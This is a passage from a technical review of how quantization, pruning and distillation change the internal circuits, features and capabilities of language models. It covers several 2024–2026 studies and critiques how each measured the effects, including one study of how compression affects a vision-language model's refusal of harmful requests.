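| LLaVA | 4-bit | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 51.8% |
| LLaVA | Wanda, 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 47.5% |

Two lists of 25 components share about 22 of them at an overlap of 0.76, and about seven at an overlap of 0.16. Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning mostly keeps the original circuit, whereas quantization either reuses existing mechanisms or creates new ones. They attribute the difference to the kind of error each method adds. Rounding changes almost every weight a little, which can reorder many components with similar scores, while Wanda leaves the most heavily used weights unchanged.

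Changes in the bottom 25 components are weak evidence for new mechanisms. These components hardly affect the model's answer, so tiny score changes can reorder them, and a component can leave the list without becoming important. A new mechanism should bring new components into the top 25, but only three or four components there changed under either quantization or pruning. The rank correlations support the conclusion better, because quantization reordered the most important components more than pruning did.

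Pruning nevertheless lowered accuracy more than quantization did, by 5.4 to 7.7 points across three benchmarks compared with 1.8 to 3.4. The components of a compressed model can therefore rank much as they did in the original even when the model performs worse. Elluru and colleagues did not test whether the original model's circuit was still faithful in the compressed models, or measure how much the lists vary when the search is repeated on an unchanged model.

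### Refusal of harmful requests

In a separate experiment, Elluru and colleagues tested whether a larger model, LLaVA-v1.6-13B, still refused harmful requests after compression. They wrote 420 harmful inputs, each with a harmless counterpart, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort the replies to the harmful ones. Coherent refusals counted as genuine, replies that resembled refusals but made no sense counted as failures, and everything else counted as compliance.

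| Reply | Original | Wanda, 10% | Wanda, 30% | Wanda, 50% | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine refusal | 39.0% | 37.0% | 31.7% | 22.0% | 33.9% |
| Failure | 0.0% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| Compliance | 61.0% | 61.6% | 64.4% | 56.1% | 64.2% |

The original model's rate is low partly because 150 of the inputs pair a harmful image with a neutral request, such as asking what the image shows, and the model usually just describes it.

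The separate category for failures matters most at 50% pruning. A test that searched for refusal phrases would count failures as refusals, so the pruned model would score 44% and appear safer than the original. The 4-bit model's 5.1-point loss is a net change of about 21 replies. If the two sets of replies are treated as separate samples, they could plausibly differ that much by chance. A paired test would need the number of replies that changed in each direction, which Elluru and colleagues don't report.

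They also tried to find the components responsible for refusal by patching activations between the harmful and harmless inputs. The bridge had the largest effect, followed by attention layers 13 and 14. They then pruned half the weights in only the 30 highest-ranked components. Genuine refusals fell to 32.5%, almost the same as the 32.6% average for ten random sets of 30 components. Pruning the 51 lower-ranked components instead did more damage, with 27.7% genuine refusals and 12.6% failures.

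Elluru and colleagues infer that refusal depends on many components spread across the middle layers. The two experiments also damage components in different ways, which could explain part of the result. Patching replaces a component's entire output, while Wanda removes the weights that contribute least to it, so an essential component may still work well after pruning. The bridge's high score is also ambiguous. When the paired inputs have different images, patching the bridge swaps the image information, which could change the reply even if the bridge has no special role in refusal.

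Elluru and colleagues cite Chhabra and Khalili's *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) as earlier evidence that compression can change how language models refuse while their standard capability scores stay stable.

### Degraded signals and collapsed computation

Language models usually remain useful when quantized to 4 bits but fail almost completely at 2 bits with common methods. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the 2-bit failure is a more severe version of the 4-bit damage or a different kind. They used GPTQ to quantize Llama-3.1-8B and three other models of similar size, then tested factual recall with prompts such as "The capital of [X] is".

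The test covered only facts that the original model recalled correctly. Llama had 7,777 of these, and its 4-bit version got 2,116 wrong, a loss of 27%. The other three models lost about 12%. Llama's score on the general exam MMLU fell only from 63.4% to 61.4%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the count of lost facts ignores any that the 4-bit model newly got right. Still, a tester who looked only at MMLU would have no reason to suspect that so many facts had been lost.

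Zhou and colleagues call the usual 4-bit damage signal degradation, meaning that the computation still follows the original pattern but with less precision. They call the 2-bit damage computation collapse, meaning that essential components no longer work. These are the main tests they used to tell the two apart, mostly on facts the 4-bit model had lost:

| Test | 4-bit model | 2-bit model |
|---|---|---|
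| Find the right answer's rank among all possible next tokens | Usually still near the top | Thousands of places down |
| Convert the residual stream into a prediction after each layer | The right answer emerges in later layers, but more weakly | The right answer never emerges |
| Insert the original's activations at the last token of the subject | The right answer becomes much more probable | Almost no effect |
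| Set activations to zero at each position and layer | The same places matter as in the original | No clear pattern |
| Compare the direction of MLP outputs with the original's | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 | Cosine similarity near zero |

The third test, cross-model activation patching, targets the last token of the subject, such as the end of a country's name, because that is where the model retrieves facts about it. The later layers could still use the correct information in the 4-bit model but not in the 2-bit model.

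The researchers also quantized one type of weight at a time to see which caused the losses. Of the facts that the fully quantized Llama had lost, the model still got 90% right with only its query and key weights rounded, 54% with only its value weights rounded, and 38% with only its MLP layers rounded. Llama's attention heads therefore mostly still attended to the right positions, and much of the damage was to the information they carried and to the MLP layers. A circuit test that compares only where heads attend would miss that damage. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, attention and MLP layers were about equally sensitive.

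### Which failures are repairable

To repair the 4-bit models, Zhou and colleagues first stored the most sensitive weights at higher precision. For Llama and Mistral-7B, this meant keeping the first two layers at 8 bits. They then amplified the prediction from the layer where the model's confidence was highest. Together, these steps recovered 64% to 81% of the lost facts, depending on the model.

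These percentages probably overstate how much the repair achieved. The unrepaired models score 0% because the test consists only of facts they got wrong. When the researchers quantized Llama with AWQ, another 4-bit method, it answered 28% of the same questions correctly without any repair. Some of the recovery may therefore come from changing how the weights are rounded. The test also leaves out questions that the unrepaired models still answered correctly, so it doesn't show whether the repair made any of those answers wrong.

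The 2-bit damage was much harder to reverse. Neither Zhou and colleagues' own repair nor EoRA, an established method for correcting quantization errors, restored the fully quantized 2-bit model. They infer that it would need retraining, but they didn't test this. When they rounded only the first layer of Llama to 2 bits and left the rest at 16, accuracy on facts that the 4-bit model had kept fell from 100% to 65%. It fell to 42% with the first two layers at 2 bits, and to 2.5% with the first six.

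Signal degradation can still destroy a capability. Llama scored 57% on the mathematics problems in GSM8K at 16 bits, 51% at 4 bits, 10% at 3 bits and 1% at 2 bits. The internal measures indicated that the 3-bit model had partly kept the original structure of its computation, yet it could solve few of the problems. Small errors may matter more in a long calculation, where one wrong step can ruin the answer. A behavioural test is still needed to measure how much of the capability remains, because the term "signal degradation" describes only the type of damage.

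### Self-repair and model size

In GPT-2 small, disabling the three name-mover heads barely affects the answer because other heads compensate. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this self-repair works equally well in larger models. It used the IOI task with six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data.

They damaged retrieval heads, which help find the right name and copy it into the prediction. They compared the contribution those heads lost with the effect on the final logit difference:

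$$H = D - R - B - N$$

D, the deficit, is the logit difference that the damaged heads no longer contribute directly. H, the output harm, is how much the model's final logit difference falls. R is the compensation from copy-suppression heads, which normally make the right answer less likely but do so less strongly after the damage. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the model's final rescaling of the residual stream. If nothing compensated, H would equal D.

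Zeroing the same number of heads damages some models more than others, so Gupta and colleagues adjusted the damage to give each model a deficit of about 0.8. All figures in the table are in logits.

| Pythia model | Deficit (D) | Less suppression (R) | Other components (B) | Rescaling (N) | Output harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
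| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smallest models fully compensated for the deficit, and their average preference for the right name rose slightly. In the three largest, between 54% and 68% of the deficit reached the output. The change occurs abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The source of the repair varied greatly, even among the small models.

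Part of the explanation is that copy-suppression heads reduce the right answer's lead by 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model has less suppression to remove. Its backup heads still help, since output harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88 when the researchers stopped selected backup heads from responding to the damage. Other heads may counteract the backup heads, but Gupta and colleagues haven't tested this.

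They then damaged the retrieval heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits. In the smallest Pythia model, 55% of the deficit reached the output, compared with 91% in the largest. In the OPT family, the share rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. They also pruned half of all attention heads, sparing the copy-suppression heads. Larger models compensated less when the pruned half included many important retrieval heads, but compensation showed no steady trend with size when they chose the heads at random.

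These experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, which is that compression hurts more as language models scale. They show how much of a given amount of damage reaches the output, but the total harm also depends on how much damage compression causes. Pythia-1.4B and 2.8B never reached the intended deficit of 0.5 logits under 4-bit rounding, even with 40 and 170 retrieval heads quantized. A large model could therefore repair less damage but also be damaged less by the same compression setting. The experiments also left most of the model uncompressed. The original logit differences were about 4 to 5, so the model would still answer a typical prompt correctly after a loss of 0.6.

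Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a compression setting that is safe for a small model is safe for a larger one. They also show that the output alone is a poor guide to a circuit's condition. In one test with deliberately poor rounding, ten quantized heads in Pythia-410M lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, while the output lost only 0.54.

### Following features with a sparse autoencoder

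Testing heads and layers can miss changes in the information they carry. Researchers can make a finer comparison by looking at features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents some property of the input. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands.

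Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, took published sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and applied them, unchanged, to quantized versions of the models. Keeping the autoencoder fixed ensures that any difference comes from the model, because a newly trained autoencoder could find different features even in the same model. Duan ran both versions on the same text and calculated the correlation for each feature j:

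$$c_j = \text{corr}\left(z_j^{\text{original}},\ z_j^{\text{compressed}}\right)$$

where z is the feature's activation at each token. A feature survived if its correlation was above 0.9, was damaged if it was below 0.5, and was degraded if it fell between. Duan counted only features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original. The quantization was plain rounding, without the corrections that GPTQ makes.

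| Bits | Pythia-70M, features surviving | Pythia-70M, perplexity | Gemma-2-2B, features surviving | Gemma-2-2B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Gemma's perplexity improved at 7 bits even though 18.7% of its features degraded. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by just 4%, but only about half of the features survived. No feature fell below 0.5 at 6 bits, so rounding had degraded them without making them unrecognizable.

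Weak features were the least likely to survive. Duan grouped Gemma's features by their highest activation in the original model. At 6 bits, 92% of the strongest quarter survived, but only 5% of the weakest quarter did. A small error can easily hide a weak signal. A tester can use this pattern to identify features at risk before compressing the model.

The perplexity result is less certain than the feature result. Gemma's perplexity before compression was 459, partly because Duan split the text into short blocks. In a version of the test with more context, it was 46 before compression and again improved at 7 bits. But 46 is still high for a modern model of this size, and a model that is working normally might not show the same improvement.

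The survival rates also depend heavily on the layer and threshold, so a rate means little without them. At 6 bits, 62% of Pythia's features survived in layer 4, where Duan ran the main test, but 99.95% survived in layer 2. In layer 4, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 raised the rate to 80%, and raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced the rate to 44%.

### Training a crosscoder on both models

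A fixed autoencoder can detect only features of the original model. A crosscoder learns one set of features from both models together, so it can also find features that exist only in the compressed one. For each feature, it learns one direction in the original's activations and another in the compressed model's. The relative length of the two directions shows which model uses the feature more, and the cosine similarity between them shows whether the feature still points the same way.

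Elluru and colleagues trained crosscoders on the image encoders of BLIP-VQA and LLaVA. In BLIP-VQA, the pruned model shared 98% of its features with the original, but those features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10. The 4-bit model shared 64%, with a similarity of 0.69. The differences were smaller in LLaVA, where the pruned model shared 92% with a similarity of 0.47, and the quantized model shared 76% with a similarity of 0.73. Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps more features but rotates them, while quantization replaces more features but leaves the remaining ones better aligned.

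These percentages may be unreliable. Each crosscoder had to learn thousands of features from about 470 of the 672 samples, with one set of activations per image. Where the researchers report the share of features that were never active, it ranges from 24% to 86%. They also fitted the boundary between shared and exclusive features separately for each compression method. On their scale of relative length, where 0.5 means equal lengths, LLaVA features counted as shared up to 0.96 under quantization but only up to 0.55 under pruning. Part of the difference in sharing could therefore come from the different boundaries.

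A similarity of 0.10 is also hard to reconcile with the modest loss of accuracy. It means the two directions are almost perpendicular, and pruning didn't retrain the later layers to use the new directions. If the features the model relies on had turned that far, accuracy would probably have fallen by much more than seven points.

### Why a changed feature is not a lost capability

Neither feature test measured whether the changed features matter for a particular task. A model may have thousands of features that contribute nothing to IOI, and losing half of them would not affect its IOI performance. Even a relevant feature can change without consequences if later layers still read it correctly or other features carry the same information. Duan notes that Borobia and colleagues (2026) found that a feature's survival in pruned models did not necessarily predict its causal importance.

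A feature can also be damaged even when the correlation is high. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so if compression halved a feature's activation on every token, the correlation would still be 1. The feature would count as having survived even if it had become too weak to affect the answer.

To connect features to a capability, a tester could first find features that affect the original model's answers on the relevant prompts, then set each one in the compressed model to its original value and measure how much of the lost logit difference returns. If restoring a badly degraded feature has no effect, its degradation probably did not damage the capability.

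### Counting neurons

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) looked for internal changes in 4-bit and 8-bit versions of six open models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. In the first, middle and last layers, they counted the MLP neurons whose activations stayed near zero throughout a dataset ("dead" neurons) and, in five of the models, those that contributed most to the predictions ("salient" neurons).

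Quantization hardly changed the number of dead neurons. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.4% of neurons were dead at both 16 and 4 bits. The number of salient neurons changed more, but in no consistent direction. At 4 bits it rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. Singh and Sajjad report no drastic change that would discourage quantization.

Their accuracy results are less reassuring. Most losses were between 1 and 4 points, but the 8-bit version of Phi-2 lost 17 points at judging whether film reviews were positive, and the 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B lost 14 points at recognizing toxic comments. Phi-2's share of dead neurons in the first layer was 21.5% both before and after 8-bit quantization, so counting dead neurons would not have revealed the loss. Even when the counts match, different neurons may be dead, and a capability may depend on a few neurons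 that barely affect the total.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

The results for 4-bit quantization mostly suggest that the main computation is preserved. Elluru and colleagues found that the most important components in their models were largely the same before and after quantization, and Zhou and colleagues found that factual recall still depended on the same positions and layers. Both results are consistent with the original mechanism still operating, but with errors. Those errors can be serious enough that a model loses facts, as Llama did.

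Elluru and colleagues claim that quantization creates new mechanisms, which appears to conflict with these findings. Most of the conflict disappears if the claim applies only to minor components and features, where their evidence for it is strongest. The studies also used different models, tasks and 4-bit methods, and Elluru and colleagues left the language model uncompressed in their circuit comparison.

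The disagreement over whether pruning and quantization do the same kind of damage is harder to resolve. Elluru and colleagues report clear differences in both circuits and features. Duan found similar damage when comparing 6-bit quantization with pruning that had a similar effect on perplexity. The sets of features lost under each method had an overlap of 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma, compared with 0.24 and 0.37 expected by chance. But Duan removed only 16 to 18% of the weights, while Elluru and colleagues removed half. The two methods may damage the same weak features when compression is mild and differ only when it is heavier.

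The studies also reach different conclusions about how much quantization changes a model, largely because they measure different things. At 4 bits, Singh and Sajjad's neuron counts stayed fairly stable, but only about one in eight of the features Duan followed survived. Duan used plain rounding, while Singh and Sajjad used a more careful method, which could explain some of the gap. The stable counts don't contradict Duan's result, though, because a count can stay the same even if every neuron in it changes.

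None of the five studies compared the original and compressed models on one capability using both a targeted behavioural test and a faithfulness test of the original's complete circuit. Gupta and colleagues came closest by measuring both the heads and the output for one task, but they damaged selected heads instead of compressing the whole model.

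## What has been found in distilled models

Distillation is the hardest form of compression to check with a circuit test, because the student may have fewer layers than its teacher and doesn't have to use the same method. Testers therefore have to define what counts as the same circuit before they look for it.

### Defining the same circuit by function

The practical solution is to define the circuit by what it does, so that a student has the teacher's circuit if it carries out the same steps, in whichever layers. For indirect object identification (IOI), the student would have to detect the repeated name, move that information to the end of the sentence, and use it to copy the other name. At each step, the tester compares what the two models' components read and write, and how altering the information they carry changes the answer.

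Attention patterns show only which tokens a head attends to. In GPT-2 small, for example, name-mover heads and negative name-mover heads both attend to "Mary" but have opposite effects on the answer.

The verdict also depends on how much detail the tester uses to describe the steps. "Find the names and output the one that occurs once" fits almost any model that does the task correctly. A description that includes induction heads would rule out a student that detects the repeated name only with duplicate-token heads. Testers should write the description before they examine the student, because otherwise they can always find one that fits.

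### One capability lost and one mostly kept

Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the six-layer DistilGPT-2 against its teacher, GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts for each of two tasks, IOI and greater-than.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| IOI accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| IOI mean logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Greater-than accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
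| Total probability of valid years | 0.855 | 0.750 |
| Perplexity on simple stories | 11.5 | 17.6 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 33.0 | 49.3 |

Guessing between the two names would give 50% on IOI, so the student is biased towards the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour names that occur often, since the wrong name appears twice in each prompt, but they did not test this. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, also got an IOI score of −0.29 for DistilGPT-2, compared with 3.26 for the teacher.

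Faumi and Sumanathilaka then looked for a student head that had taken over the name-movers' role. They compared the attention patterns of five teacher heads with those of the student components that contributed most directly to the answer. The closest match was between student head 1.6 and teacher head 11.2, whose patterns had a correlation of 0.78. A name-mover should also attend more to the correct name than to the repeated one. The paper has no usable score for this on the 0.78 pair, but when it compares head 1.6 with two other teacher name-movers, the student head's score is negative, which means it attends more to the repeated name despite its high correlation with head 11.2.

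On the greater-than task, the largest direct contributions to the answer came from head 9.1 and MLP layers 9 and 10 in the teacher, and from head 4.1 and MLP layers 4 and 5 in the student. The two heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation preserved the circuit by moving the comparison step from the teacher's layer 9 to the student's layer 4.

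The correlation is less striking next to their figures for ordinary text. When they paired layers at similar relative depths, the attention patterns of corresponding heads had an average cosine similarity of 0.894. Cosine similarity is not directly comparable to correlation, but heads in these two models evidently tend to have similar attention patterns.

They also didn't patch or disable head 4.1, so they haven't shown that the student needs it. They restored the clean outputs of two early heads that they class as reading the start year. Restoring each one recovered about half the probability that the corrupted prompt had removed, slightly less than in the teacher. They didn't test whether the start-year information then travels through head 4.1 to the answer, and they acknowledge that the full causal chain remains unverified.

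### Relocated or inherited

Whether a head's function moved to a different layer during distillation depends on how the student was initialized. Hugging Face's *Distil* (2019), the notes published with the training code, says that DistilBERT was initialized from "a few layers of the teacher", the language model BERT, and that the same method was applied to GPT-2. It doesn't list the layers. If student layer 4 began as a copy of teacher layer 9, then student head 4.1 began as a copy of teacher head 9.1, and the two are similar because of that copying.

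The head numbers strongly suggest that this is what happened. Haskins and Adams matched heads by function on a different task, continuing a sequence of numbers, and paired teacher heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 with student heads 2.4, 3.11 and 4.1. The number within the layer is the same in all three pairs. The order of heads within a layer has no meaning, so if the student had developed these functions independently, all three numbers would match by chance about once in 1,728 (12³) cases.

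The pairs also indicate which layers the developers copied. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the selection as every other layer, but strict alternation cannot produce all three pairs. Spacing six layers as evenly as possible from the teacher's first to its last gives layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, which fits all three. Two looser matches from Haskins and Adams also fit. They paired a name-mover with student head 5.2. If those layers were copied, 5.2 would be a copy of 11.2, one of the teacher's backup name-movers. They also paired an induction head with student head 3.10, which would be a copy of 7.10, a head that Faumi and Sumanathilaka class as an induction head. Comparing the two models' weights would show which layers were copied, since copied heads should still resemble their originals more than they resemble other heads.

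If this list of layers is right, it changes the interpretation of both results. For greater-than, it would mean that distillation kept a head that was already there. That would still help show whether the capability survived, but it would not be evidence that training can rebuild a late-layer mechanism in a shallower network.

The student would have started with copies of two of the three name-movers in the published IOI circuit (9.6 and 9.9) and two of the four S-inhibition heads (7.3 and 7.9), although Faumi and Sumanathilaka write that the circuit's heads in layers 6 to 11 have no direct counterpart in the student. It would have had no copies of the circuit's four induction heads, which are all in layers 5 and 6. The copying therefore removed the middle of the circuit and kept much of its end, and training did not reconnect the remaining heads.

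It would also mean that they ran one of their tests on the wrong heads. They patched seven student heads that have the same layer and head numbers as early heads in the teacher's IOI circuit, and recovered almost none of the behaviour. For example, they tested student head 4.11 as a previous-token head because teacher head 4.11 is one. But Haskins and Adams found that function in student head 2.11, where it would be if teacher layer 4 had been copied into student layer 2. The lack of recovery from head 4.11 is therefore weak evidence about whether the student can still track previous tokens.

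The result for head 1.5, one of the two early heads in the greater-than test, is harder to explain. The head had a similar effect in both models, although student layer 1 would be a copy of teacher layer 2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report no scores for neighbouring heads, so it is unclear whether head 1.5 differs from them in either model.

### Is depth the reason?

Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives distillation if its critical computations fit within the student's depth. They present this as a candidate explanation, since they studied only two circuits in one pair of models.

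Six layers are enough for IOI, though. DistilBERT, which also has six layers to its teacher's twelve, scored 3.69 on IOI in Haskins and Adams's tests, compared with BERT's 5.27. BERT models read text in both directions, so they may use a different method from GPT-2. But even in GPT-2, the longest chain in the circuit has about four steps, from previous-token heads through induction and S-inhibition heads to name-movers, which can fit in six layers.

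The choice of copied layers could explain the difference just as well. The student inherited the main greater-than head, along with the MLPs from teacher layers 9 and 11, but lost a link in the IOI chain. To separate the two explanations, researchers could distil several six-layer students from different sets of GPT-2 layers, with the same training, and test which ones keep IOI.

### What the circuit analysis added

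Scoring the two names on 1,000 prompts was enough to show that DistilGPT-2 had lost IOI, without a circuit test. Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that aggregate measures hide the failure, which is true in that perplexity doesn't show which capability was lost. But the student's perplexity was about 50% higher than the teacher's on both sets of text, so a tester would have had little reason to assume that every capability was intact. Hugging Face reported a smaller gap after fine-tuning both models on Wikipedia text, with a perplexity of 18.5 for the student and 15.0 for the teacher.

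The analysis is more useful on the greater-than task, because the student's score of 87.3% doesn't show how it gets its answers. The student has a similar head in a similar role, which makes it more likely that it still compares years much as the teacher does. A complete causal test would make that conclusion much firmer, as would checking that both models fail on the same unusual prompts, such as those in which a war "ended" in the first year mentioned.

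### Greater dependence on single heads

Haskins and Adams describe in more detail a circuit that survived distillation. Their prompts contain four rising numbers among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and the model has to produce the next number. The logit difference is the logit of that number minus the logit of the last number shown. It averaged 6.11 for GPT-2 small and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2, so both models do the task confidently.

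They built each model's circuit by replacing one component at a time with its average output on corrupted prompts, and kept the components whose replacement reduced the logit difference by at least 20%. Each circuit alone retained about 80% of its full model's score. The table shows the effect of disabling individual heads. The logit figures are calculated from the percentages and each model's normal score.

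| Function of the head | Teacher head | Loss in teacher | Student head | Loss in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect similar items | 1.5 | 28% (1.7 logits) | None found | – |
| Detect the numbers | 4.4 | 33% (2.0 logits) | 2.4 | 88% (3.3 logits) |
| Move the numbers to the end | 7.11 | 42% (2.5 logits) | 3.11 | 73% (2.7 logits) |
| Produce the next number | 9.1 | 35% (2.1 logits) | 4.1 | 78% (2.9 logits) |

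Haskins and Adams conclude that the student depends more heavily on single heads because it has fewer backups. The percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat because the student's score starts lower. Removing the head that moves the numbers lowers both models' scores by about the same number of logits. Removing the head that detects the numbers lowers the student's score much more than the teacher's, in both logits and percentages.

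Evidence beyond attention patterns also supports these matches. For the heads that move the numbers, Haskins and Adams put clean activations into corrupted runs. Restoring teacher head 7.11 recovered 8.3 times as much of the answer as restoring the next best head in its layer. For student head 3.11, the ratio was 6.4. For the heads that produce the next number, they examined which tokens each head's output favours. The right number was among the top five in 87% of prompts for teacher head 9.1 and 97% for student head 4.1. The last number shown was among the top five in 59% of prompts for the teacher's head, but only 4% for the student's. Training therefore made head 4.1 more specialized, even if it began as a copy of the teacher's head.

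Haskins and Adams also describe some functions as merged or discarded. The student's MLP layer 4 resembles the teacher's MLP layers 9 and 10, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, and the correct number emerges at corresponding depths in the two models. They infer that the student's layer performs the functions of both teacher layers, but they did not test this by swapping activations. The student has no match for the teacher's head 1.5 or for its MLP layer 8, which slightly lowered the teacher's score. Haskins and Adams suggest that distillation drops less important functions and filters out counterproductive ones. But layers 1 and 8 were probably not among those copied into the student. The student probably never had these components, so their absence doesn't show that training selected against them.

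### Average damage across all components

Haskins and Adams disabled each attention head and MLP layer in turn and calculated the average loss on the number task. They did this for three teacher-student pairs, including Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron-4B. Nvidia made Minitron-4B by removing half of the Llama model's 32 layers and then distilling.

| Pair | Average loss in teacher | Average loss in student | Ratio |
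|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2 | 3.1% | 12.2% | 4.0 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron-4B | 0.8% | 2.2% | 2.6 |

They interpret the students' higher losses as reduced robustness. But each student has half as many components as its teacher. If both spread the same work evenly over their components, disabling one would remove twice as large a share in the student, so we would expect a ratio of about 2 from size alone. All three ratios are higher than that, but when the teachers' losses are doubled, their 95% intervals overlap the students' in every pair. The results therefore suggest, but don't establish, that the students are more fragile than their size explains, particularly DistilGPT-2.

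Haskins and Adams connect sensitivity to damage inside the model with failures on unfamiliar inputs. They cite Hendrycks and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that distilled models often match their teachers on familiar data but perform worse on altered data. Haskins and Adams did not test whether the students whose performance dropped most after losing a component also failed most often on new inputs.

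### An alignment score

Analysing circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams also propose an automatic score for how closely a student's computation matches its teacher's. They first give each component an influence I between 0 and 1, by measuring the loss when they disable it and dividing by the largest loss in the same model. Each teacher component t is then paired with the student component s whose activations are most similar. With S for that similarity and M for the set of pairs, the alignment score is

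$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(t,s)\in M} S(t,s)\left(1 - |I_t - I_s|\right)$$

A score of 1 means that every pair has equal influence and activations that are identical by this measure. Adding random noise to DistilGPT-2's activations lowered the score to about 0.2, so it responds to large disruptions. But the paper's own results show that it responds poorly to the loss of a capability.

| Pair | Task | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference | Alignment |
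|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Minitron | Numbers as digits | 3.54 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Numbers as digits | 6.11 | 3.75 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Numbers as words | 3.81 | −1.64 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | IOI | 3.26 | −0.29 | 0.92 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | IOI | 5.27 | 3.69 | 0.88 |

DistilGPT-2 fails IOI despite an alignment score of 0.92, while DistilBERT succeeds with a score of 0.88. A tester who required a score of 0.9 would have approved DistilGPT-2 and rejected DistilBERT.

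This happens because most components have almost no influence on a given task in either model, and every such pair with similar activations adds nearly 1 to the sum. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers in total. If ten of them performed the whole task and the student lost all ten functions, but every other pair matched perfectly, the score would still be 146/156, or 0.94. Dividing by the largest loss in each model also hides how strong the behaviour is, because the most important component gets an influence of 1 even if it hardly affects the answer.

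Haskins and Adams recommend using the score alongside task tests to choose between students that perform about equally well. That is a more reasonable use, but small differences are still hard to interpret. For GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on digits, the score was 0.945 with 384 prompts and 0.865 with 100. Changing how they paired components or scaled influence gave 100-prompt scores between 0.81 and 0.95. The three model pairs ranked in the same order throughout.

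### When a changed mechanism matters

A changed mechanism is harmless if the student carries out the same steps in different places, or if it lacks a component that only made the teacher worse. Minitron has half as many layers as its teacher and does slightly better on digits. Merging two MLP layers into one would also be harmless if the merged layer computes the same thing as the original two over the whole range of inputs.

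A student model may replace a step with a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in familiar text. Cindy Wu, Lubana and colleagues studied this problem in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2024). According to Haskins and Adams's summary, the paper tested students on counterfactual inputs, which change one property of an example to reveal whether a model depends on it. Standard distillation often led students to adopt simple, spurious cues instead of the teacher's reasoning. This happened less when training also made the student match the teacher's sensitivity to small changes in the input, or the relations between the teacher's internal representations. Neither addition guaranteed that the whole mechanism would transfer.

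A tester who suspects such a cue can learn most from prompts on which the cue and the teacher's method give different answers. If DistilGPT-2 does favour the most frequent name, it should get IOI right when extra sentences mention Mary more often than John, and wrong when they mention John more often. The teacher's answer should stay the same. This result would show what the student does instead of IOI and on which inputs it will fail.

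The number task shows that a surviving circuit can encourage too much confidence. On digits, DistilGPT-2 makes the next number about 43 times as probable as the last one shown, and its head for producing the next number looks even more specialized than the teacher's. When the same sequences are written in words such as "four" and "five", DistilGPT-2 makes repeating the last number about five times as probable as continuing, while the teacher still continues correctly. A simple behavioural test with number words revealed this failure, which nothing in the digit circuit had indicated.

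Dependence on single heads is a more plausible reason to think further compression could harm the student. Engineers often quantize a student after distilling it, and rounding errors in head 2.4 would affect a function that DistilGPT-2 seems poorly able to replace. The teacher loses only a third of its score without the corresponding head. Quantizing both models in the same way and comparing how much each loses on the number task would test whether the student is more vulnerable.

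## How a passed circuit test can reassure falsely

A compressed model can pass a circuit test even though compression has damaged or destroyed the capability. Most causes are avoidable because they lie in how the experimenter sets up or interprets the test.

### Prompts narrower than the capability

A model may use different components for different versions of one task. Compression can then preserve the components used for the tested version and damage the others. Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between the subject-verb agreement circuits for two groups of sentence templates in GPT-2 small. DistilGPT-2 continues numbers written as digits, using a circuit much like its teacher's, but can't continue the same numbers written as words.

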